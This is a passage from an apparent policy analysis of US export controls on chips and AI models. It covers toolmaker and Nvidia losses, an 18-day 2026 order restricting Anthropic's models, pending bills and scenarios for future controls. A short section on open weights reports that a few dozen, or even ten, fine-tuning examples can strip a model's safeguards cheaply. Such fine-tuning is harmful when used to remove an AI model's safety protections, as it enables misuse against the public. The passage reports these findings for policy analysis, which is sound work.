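A second CSIS report on toolmakers that month reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argue that American controls have "turbocharged" China's effort to replace American tools with Chinese, Japanese and European ones. They argue that American toolmakers will therefore have less to spend on research and could lose their lead. The toolmakers Applied Materials and Onto Innovation paid for this report, and the RAND Corporation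 supported Allen's.

Both reports accept that Chinese toolmakers are growing quickly, but they disagree about why. Allen points out that China set targets for replacing foreign chipmaking equipment in 2015, well before the modern controls. Research spending at eight large Chinese toolmakers was already rising fast before 2021 and has risen a little more slowly since. In 2023 Chinese companies still supplied only 9.6 percent of the equipment that factories in China bought, or 15 percent by another estimate.

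This is good evidence that the controls did not create China's toolmaking industry, but weaker evidence that they didn't speed it up, because, as Allen says, the rush to buy foreign machines may have temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones. He also writes that from 2019 the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC had more than 800 people working to remove American technology, before any significant control applied to it. Crosignani and colleagues report that Han, Jiang and Mei, in a paper accepted by *Management Science*, found that American controls encouraged innovation in China. The controls probably strengthened a policy that China would have followed anyway.

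### Nvidia's missing market

Chinese orders made up more than 20 percent of Nvidia's sales in 2022, according to *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026). After the October 2023 rule, Nvidia warned investors that its Chinese sales would drop, and its finance chief said the forecast for the next quarter would have been higher without the rule (Fortune, 2023).

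The April 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip caused the clearest loss. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and materials it no longer expected to use, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of the chips that quarter. Officials promised licences in July, but by autumn Nvidia had sold only about $50 million worth of H20s under them, according to Game Industry Library (2025), which summarises the company's accounts.

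In October 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that the company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Nvidia's forecasts in August and November 2026 assumed no sales of data-centre chips to China. *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the November forecast. These forecasts do not measure market share, and zero understates what Nvidia has earned from Chinese demand. Nvidia also sold chips to foreign data centres that rented them to Chinese companies, and it earned revenue from most of the chips that smugglers later took to China.

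Chinese regulators also caused part of the loss. They discouraged purchases of the H20 and later of the H200, although the H200 was better than the Chinese chips on offer.

Meanwhile, Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled without China, from $57.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025 to $115.8 billion a year later. Huang had estimated that China could be worth about $50 billion to the company in 2025. If Nvidia could have made chips for China in addition to those it sold elsewhere, the controls cost it far more than the $4.5 billion charge. But if its suppliers were already at full capacity, sales to China would mostly have replaced sales to other customers.

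Law professors Bloomfield and Gordon accept that lost sales may not reduce output while capacity is short, but argue that they still matter for research because companies invest more in it when they expect a larger market. The economic literature broadly supports the claim about market size, but nobody has shown that Nvidia cut its research because of the controls. The New York Fed result on investment doesn't settle this question because it concerns capital spending rather than research spending.

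The largest loss estimates assume much stricter controls than those in force. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), a report for the think tank ITIF, modelled a complete end to American chip sales to China and estimated that American companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. In the model, companies in South Korea, the EU, Taiwan and Japan would gain about $62 billion of that, and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion. ITIF wants controls kept to a minimum, but its figures also support persuading allies to adopt the same controls.

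### What the June order cost

The order to Anthropic interrupted service for every customer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and most of them went without it for 18 days. Its effect on the company's revenue is unknown. As the investment newsletter Weiss Ratings points out, Anthropic released revenue figures about two and a half months apart, an interval too long to isolate the effect of such a short shutdown. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it.

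Other estimates are predictions. While the order was in force, the forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by 21 May 2027 from about 88 percent to 78 percent. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) expected developers to hesitate before releasing strong models and foreign customers to gradually switch to models from their own countries. Even after access returned, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of the people using AI models.

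The order could also have harmed Anthropic's research if it had lasted. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading American developers were born abroad. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of these companies' engineers. This conclusion overstates the effect, because many people born abroad have become citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

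**Security teams** objected at once. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signers argued that defenders needed the best tools while their adversaries were improving quickly, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that they also described Anthropic's models as good, but not uniquely so, at finding software flaws.

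That last claim weakens both the case for the order and the complaint. If other models could find the same flaws, neither attackers nor defenders lost much when Fable 5 went offline.

Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, says in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the team behind its Firefox browser fixed 271 bugs in a single release after an early version of Mythos found them. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects by late May, and developers had fixed 97 of them, or about 6 percent. Krikorian concludes that the scarce resource is people to sort and repair flaws. An 18-day pause in finding more flaws therefore probably did limited harm, except where teams were also using the models to write repairs. No one has linked a successful attack to the shutdown.

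Rival developers used the order in their marketing. The Chinese company Z.ai gave subscribers its GLM-5.2 model the next day and published the weights on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Rio de Janeiro's city government released a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

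Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three announcements responses to the American order. The slogans were responses, but Z.ai must have been training GLM-5.2 for months, so the order can only have affected when and how the company launched the model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* similarly interprets the odd weekend release as an easy marketing win.

GLM-5.2 was a reasonable substitute for some work. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it beat Fable 5 on a test of training other models but came third on a test of business documents, scoring 1,266 to Fable 5's 1,587. If the document scores follow the standard Elo formula from chess, evaluators would prefer GLM-5.2's document to Fable 5's about 14 percent of the time.

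For evidence of actual use, Graylin and Rosenwasser cite OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of the traffic among its top models in 2026. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the second covers only the top models. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to switch models, so its traffic is weak evidence of what a bank with an Anthropic contract would do. The rise began about 18 months before the June order. It shows that foreign customers had alternatives, but there is no published evidence that the order caused them to switch.

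### Benefits without a price

Supporters of controls say that lost sales are the wrong measure. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, accepts that controls reduce American profits but argues that companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. It considers it worse for China to catch up using imported technology and for Chinese companies then to displace American ones everywhere. *Securing Technological Leadership*, the 2025 revision of the New York Fed study, cites a theoretical model in which broad chip restrictions leave the United States better off overall, but says there is no systematic evidence comparing the economic losses with the gains in security.

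The security benefit is hard to measure because it consists largely of things that did not happen. Chinese developers are perhaps seven or eight months behind and short of chips, but it is uncertain how much of that is due to the controls. The military value to the United States of a delay of several months depends on secret programmes and on whether there is a war in that time.

The costs are only somewhat clearer. Stockpiling raises sales just before they fall, and American rules and Chinese policy both reduce the same purchases, so their effects are hard to separate. The most serious cost, a permanent loss of the Chinese market to Chinese suppliers, would take a decade or more to show up.

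A cost of $130 billion between 2010 and 2022 comes to $10 billion a year, or about 1.5 percent of what the United States spent on defence. Whether that was worth it depends on how much the controls weakened China's army, so more precise cost estimates would do little to settle the disagreement.

### When losses lead to looser rules

Bloomfield and Gordon have an economic explanation for the recent reversals. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65 percent of American research and development, and it was the only buyer of semiconductors in their first years. A company that lost sales to the Soviet bloc could not risk angering the government, its best customer. By 2024 the government's share of research and development funding had fallen to 19 percent, and Nvidia reported no direct federal contracts. Qualcomm made almost half its 2025 sales to companies based in China. The chief executives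 of Nvidia, Micron, Apple and Tesla accompanied President Trump to Beijing in May 2026, which gave them an unusually good opportunity to lobby.

This explains why companies resist controls harder than they once did. It does not predict very well which controls officials relax:

| Control | Industry's loss or complaint | Result | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 1990s | Lost foreign sales | Relaxed in 2000 | Foreign substitutes; pressure in Congress |
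| Satellites, 1999 | Lost orders | Kept until 2014 | Congress had fixed the control by law |
| Listed Chinese buyers, 2010–22 | About $130 billion in market value | Lists grew | Losses spread over many suppliers |
| Revised chip rule, October 2023 | Lower Nvidia sales in China | Kept | Strong demand elsewhere |
| H20, April 2025 | $4.5 billion charge | Reversed in July 2025 | China was restricting magnets |
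| H200, before December 2025 | Nvidia had almost no Chinese sales of AI chips | Relaxed | A payment to the government; fear of helping Huawei |
| Anthropic's models, June 2026 | All customers cut off | Lifted after 18 days | Anthropic changed its safeguards |
| Rented computing power, November 2026 | Nvidia wanted more exports | Imposed | The Megaspeed scandal |

The size of companies' losses doesn't reliably predict whether governments will relax controls. Listings that cost suppliers some $130 billion in market value were followed by more listings, while a charge of $4.5 billion came just before a reversal. Financial hardship alone doesn't explain the timing either, because Nvidia won permission to sell the H200 when its revenue was already growing by more than 60 percent a year.

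Who lost the money seems to matter more. Nvidia was a single famous company whose chief executive could talk to the President, while the Entity List's costs were spread across 156 suppliers, many of which may not have known they shared a grievance. Toolmakers also had trouble claiming hardship because their Chinese sales were rising, and some of their supporters asked for stricter rules on foreign competitors instead.

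Officials also needed the power to relax controls and something to gain from doing so. The administration could reverse the H20 restrictions itself, and doing so helped it get magnets from China, but satellite makers had to wait for Congress. In June 2026 Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for American institutions first, evidently because it cared about the burden on domestic users. It kept the rest of the order in place until Anthropic had repaired its filters.

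Lobbying can fail quickly when the politics change. Nvidia had spent more than a year lobbying to export more to China, with some success, but BIS tightened the rules within a week of Huang's resignation. These patterns are suggestive at best, because they rest on only eight cases, all of them well known, and several explanations fit the H20 and H200 cases equally well.

To make export controls easier to keep, Bloomfield and Gordon propose making them stricter while offering research tax credits to the industries that lose sales. Companies would then have less reason to lobby against the controls and more money for research. Bloomfield and Gordon acknowledge the objection that this would give public money to some of the richest companies in the world, and reply that governments can aim the credits narrowly at research.

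Credits might work for toolmakers, which could face a slump once Chinese factories have installed the tools they have stockpiled. They make less sense for Nvidia, whose revenue doubled without China. Credits also would not have weakened China's control over the supply of magnets, which probably contributed at least as much as Nvidia's losses to the reversal of the H20 restriction.

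## Will controls on AI models widen further?

At the end of 2026, no general American rule required a licence before foreigners could use an AI model. Commentators expect one of four outcomes: a standing licence system, a gradual fading of controls, continued swings between tighter and looser controls, or access only for trusted countries and users. Most of these commentators are also arguing for or against a policy, so their confidence is weak evidence of what will happen.

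### A standing licence system

People who expect controls to widen think they follow capability, from chips to rented computing power to the models themselves. They assume that the US government will keep seeking the largest possible lead and that officials reuse any tool that has worked once. R Street, which opposed the order to Anthropic, wrote that a power this elastic is "bound to be used again", whoever is president. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, considers it settled that the government, not the developer, will decide whether a model is too dangerous.

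Some people want controls on models to widen. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, lists "model know-how" with chips, networks and memory among the chokepoints it wants the United States to control. Controls could next extend to a model's answers. An article in Just Security argues that advanced models can probably produce technical information that arms export rules already cover. But officials designed those rules for single transfers between known parties, whereas a model continually answers anonymous users.

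The precedent is the chip rule of October 2022, which followed the letters to Nvidia and AMD by six weeks. No similar rule has followed the letter to Anthropic in almost six months. BIS had a good opportunity to issue one when it rewrote its AI rules in November, but it removed the unenforced control on weights instead.

### Fading controls

Mark Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, argues that export restrictions work for a while but encourage rival suppliers, which then "tend to stick around". Jamison thinks AI is especially prone to this because a widely used model attracts more data, feedback and compatible software. If foreign customers use a rival's model instead, that model gets those advantages.

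*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) similarly argues that the June order was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. That may be true, but Commerce lifted the order after Anthropic improved its filters, and never said that foreign substitutes were a reason. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues more carefully, accepting that controls still cause delays in chipmaking equipment but doubting that they can determine who leads in AI when developers around the world are adapting open-weight models.

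The Trump administration has shown little interest in restricting American open models. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, suggested the government opposed export controls on them.

Encryption is the usual precedent for controls on AI models. The United States dropped most of its encryption controls once foreign products were plentiful. Foreign AI models would have to keep improving to make a control pointless, because a bank with last year's model may well want this year's, while a bank that had strong encryption in 2000 had little reason to want something stronger the next year.

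### Swings

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial". The administration loosened chip controls while Congress was trying to tighten them, which made planning difficult for suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. Froman similarly warns that developers are exposed to sudden policy changes because no federal law limits what officials may do. If policy follows its record since 2025, more swings are likely, though neither source predicts that they will last forever.

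This view assumes that presidents will keep trading controls for concessions and that scandals will keep producing new controls. The H20 and the suspended subsidiaries rule are the main precedents. Presidents also face domestic political pressure in the opposite direction. Senate Democrats held a news conference to pressure Trump during his September 2026 meeting with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

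Models are less useful than processors in trade negotiations, however. Nvidia wants to sell to China, so a licence is worth something to Beijing. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse Chinese customers under their own policies, and lifting an export control would not change that. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities have also told users to uninstall Anthropic's models. Shocks could still produce sudden orders on models, as happened in June, but trade talks give both sides less reason to reverse them than to reverse controls on processors.

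### Trusted countries and users

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued in July that Washington already had a licensing regime in practice, because officials could allow a model's release to everyone, ban it or limit it to approved users. MacCarthy expected China to do something similar by keeping its best models closed. China's October draft is less restrictive than that. It promises automatic licences for new open releases and does not restrict most online access.

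The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the debate focuses too much on chips and too little on cloud services, APIs and identity checks. Chatham House wants governments to combine limits on the computing power available for training, on who can rent advanced systems through the cloud, and on which requests a model will answer, for whom and in what quantity. An adversary would find it harder to get around all three than any one of them. But Chatham House warns that gaps will open between countries unless allies run the system together.

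The precedents are the list of approved organisations that got Mythos 5 back in June and the country tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule. This view assumes that governments can tolerate some leakage as long as they know who the main users are, and that allies will accept a system in which Washington decides whom to trust. Seventeen EU members disliked such a system when they were in the rule's middle tier.

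### How models differ from chips

A thief who obtains a model's weights can make as many copies as there are chips to run them, whereas a smuggled H200 is only one chip. A chip control that stops nine shipments out of ten is still largely effective, but a control on weights can fail completely after one leak. This makes controls on weights more likely to fade. With online access, Tech Policy Press explains, the weights never leave the United States, so the developer can still cut users off. Governments that want lasting control therefore have a reason to regulate access instead, through licences or trusted-user schemes.

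**Concentration of production.** Computing power is still highly concentrated. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures that put about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and about 15 percent in China. The best models also come from a few companies, but their lead over competitors is smaller. A foreign customer who loses Claude can use Kimi K3 for ordinary office work with little trouble, which again makes controls more likely to fade. K3 is a weaker substitute for cyber work, so controls could fade for most uses and survive for a few dangerous ones.

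**Identifying users.** Inspectors can check a chip's serial number and visit the building where it is supposed to be. R Street points out that a hosted model has no inventory to inspect. And nothing in the June order stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner. Developers' identity checks make both trusted access and a ban on foreigners more practical, but they don't prevent forwarding.

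A chip can stay useful for many years, but a particular model soon loses its lead. According to Stanford figures that Gomes cites, the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, released in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. A control on one named model will therefore stop mattering fairly quickly, even if no one repeals it. A licence system would last only if its criteria rose as the best models improved. Controls on older models could then fade, as encryption controls did, while officials restrict each new generation, which is the main subject of disagreement.

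### After a developer publishes the weights

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, written for the legal site Lawfare, Khawam (2026) starts from the premise that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One of these must come before publication, and the others must involve something scarcer than the weights file.

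Requiring a licence before publication would be effective against the developer but would largely end open release. According to an article in Just Security, the developer would have to check who its users were, which is incompatible with letting anyone download the model. The requirement would also do little about misuse by Americans. And if developers in other countries kept publishing their models, foreign users could still get those.

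Once a model is published, controls are most likely to target the websites that distribute it and the chips that run it. MacCarthy proposes that cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face should host foreign open models only if they pass American safety tests. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) criticizes the voluntary federal review for leaving out open models, including American ones. Checks on hosting sites could protect American companies from an unsafe model, but they could not keep an American model from the Chinese army, which would need only one copy on a server elsewhere.

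Chip controls offer more leverage over heavy use, because anyone who wants to run thousands of copies of a large model, or to retrain it extensively, needs a data centre. Gomes proposes building controls into the hardware, for instance by having chips keep verifiable records of training runs and limiting computing power for work without such records. Gomes acknowledges that existing chips lack this feature. Small modifications to a model also need very little computation. Britain's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes.

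Closed models share some of this weakness. Researchers cited by Gomes used OpenAI's customisation service to remove safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. Gomes therefore thinks that restricting open weights misses much of the problem and pushes users towards channels nobody monitors. The claim about unmonitored channels is plausible but hard to measure. In a survey by the research company Gartner, 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people evade workplace bans, but it is weak evidence about national ones.

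### Whom does withholding delay?

The case for withholding a model usually rests on time: attackers get it later, and defenders can prepare. Daniel Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of when this works. It compares four policies:

- **Controlled access.** The developer keeps the weights and decides who can use the model.
- **Defenders first.** Selected defenders get the model early, and the public gets it later.
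- **Safeguarded open weights.** The developer publishes the weights at once, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights.** The developer publishes the weights with few safeguards.

While the model is withheld, skilled adversaries, such as a foreign intelligence service, can look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign one. Ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, can also look for a substitute. Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding an adequate one stays constant over time, at a rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for adversaries, an average wait of about 13 months, and 0.70 for defenders, an average wait of about 17 months.

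If the developer publishes the model immediately, the capability that a group has gained after *t* years, compared with what it would have had anyway, is on average:

gain = usefulness × e^(−λt)

The second part of the formula is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. After one year, this is about 39 percent for adversaries and 50 percent for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, publication helps defenders more because adversaries are more likely to have found a substitute already. The result reverses in one of Commey's examples, where defenders find substitutes much faster and publication adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries' capability as to defenders'.

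That comparison leaves out less skilled attackers, who have few other ways to get the capability and so gain almost all of it from publication. The model therefore also includes their misuse, the wider benefits of access, the drawbacks of safeguards, and the lasting harm from weights that nobody can withdraw.

On the baseline figures, giving defenders a head start of about 1.7 years is best, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights. Controlled access comes third. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs:

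| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% |
| Defenders first | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. The share for controlled access varies from 7.7 percent with narrow ranges to 32.3 percent with wide ones. The direction in which the share moves is more useful than its exact size. Controlled access wins in 2.5 percent of cases when misuse by less skilled attackers is low and in 38.2 percent when it is high. Its share falls by about half as adversaries get faster at finding substitutes.

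The model also gives the probability that selected defenders will have protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute or the public release occurs. At the baseline rates, that probability is about 70 percent for a one-year head start and about 8 percent for the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6. On these assumptions, a short preview does little for defenders, though it may still give officials time for testing.

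Commey's inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured most of them. The model also treats access as all or nothing and puts no value on a country's economic lead, although protecting that lead is one of Washington's main reasons for export controls. It still clarifies the dispute over Fable 5 by showing what a restriction does when a hostile state already has an equivalent. The restriction takes tools from defenders without weakening that state, so the only benefits that can justify it are preventing misuse by others and avoiding any lasting harm. Anthropic's tests suggested that this was true of Fable 5 for the tasks in Amazon's report.

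### Bills in Congress

Congress is much closer to tightening chip controls than to settling who controls models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) describes an early attempt to settle that question, a bill that would have allowed but not required BIS to control exports of certain AI systems. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and apparently nobody has reintroduced it. It is awkward for Commerce, which later claimed to have the power that lawmakers saw a need to grant, though they may only have wanted to remove doubt.

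The negotiated defence bill contains three export-control measures, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The MATCH Act covers chipmaking tools. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. If Trump signs the bill in late December and the ban starts then, it will last until at least June 2028.

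BIS already presumes that it will deny licences for Blackwell chips, so the ban would change little for Nvidia at first. It would matter more to American negotiators, who could no longer offer China those chips unless the final text allows a waiver. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, cleared the new measures just before leading the hearing with Jensen Huang. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last one needed.

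Several other bills concern models directly:

- **Distillation.** In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283, which aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting the technical features of closed American models, according to a committee record from the US House of Representatives (2026).
- **Power to block models.** Senate negotiators want to give developers a legal duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would also override state AI laws.
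- **Emergency shutdown.** A bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
- **Audits.** The FRONTIER Act would require audits and transparency reports from the leading developers, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes.

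*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes another bill, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September. It would impose mandatory requirements where the June executive order relies on cooperation. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then, including the Remote Access Security Act, will have to be reintroduced.

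The Senate draft comes closest to licensing by statute, but it would let the government block a model rather than require permission for every release. This power would apply to Americans as well as foreigners. If Congress grants such a power, Commerce will have less reason to stretch export law the next time a model worries officials, so export controls on models could shrink while federal control over models grows.

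One proposal would instead limit Commerce's use of is-informed letters. On 16 June, four days after the letter to Anthropic, Representative Michael McCaul's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed putting licences under these letters through the normal interagency process. The letters would lapse after 60 days unless Commerce published them or wrote a matching regulation. McCaul had chaired the committee behind the ENFORCE Act summary, so support for AI controls does not imply support for imposing them by letter.

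The amendment is not one of the three measures The Business Times lists in the final defence bill. It would not have shortened the June order, which lasted 18 days. As drafted, the 60 days run from when Commerce issues a licence, so a letter might never lapse if Commerce refused every application under it.

### What would tell the four apart by the end of 2028?

| Expectation | What should happen by December 2028 | What would count against it |
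|---|---|---|
| Standing licence system | BIS or Congress creates a permanent licence requirement for advanced models, with criteria that apply to every developer | Two years pass with only letters and voluntary reviews |
| Fading controls | Washington lets foreigners use new models freely, and any new order on a model ends once a substitute is available | Officials restrict new models even though open ones match them on the dangerous skill |
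| Swings | Washington imposes several controls and drops or suspends most of them within a year, often around trade talks | A new control on models survives a major trade deal with China |
| Trusted access | Approved lists and identity checks become normal for the most capable models, and China begins treating buyers differently by country | Developers release models with strong cyber skills to everyone on the first day |

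Trusted access looks the most likely of these for models with strong cyber skills, because developers are already building the identity checks and officials can use them without a new law. Chip controls are more likely to swing between tighter and looser, although the defence bill would make Blackwell controls harder to reverse. A standing licence system for models would probably need another shock or an act of Congress. The United States has never enforced a control on published American weights, so "fading" doesn't quite describe their case.

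A licence system and trusted access could look alike at first, because both begin with an approved list. But when officials refuse someone, only a licence system provides a published rule and an appeal.

The early 2027 deadlines for the truce and for rented computing power will mostly test the theory of swings. Testing the other three theories will require a new model that is clearly ahead of every open model at a dangerous skill. The most useful evidence will be who gets that model in its first month, and whether those denied it can find out why.
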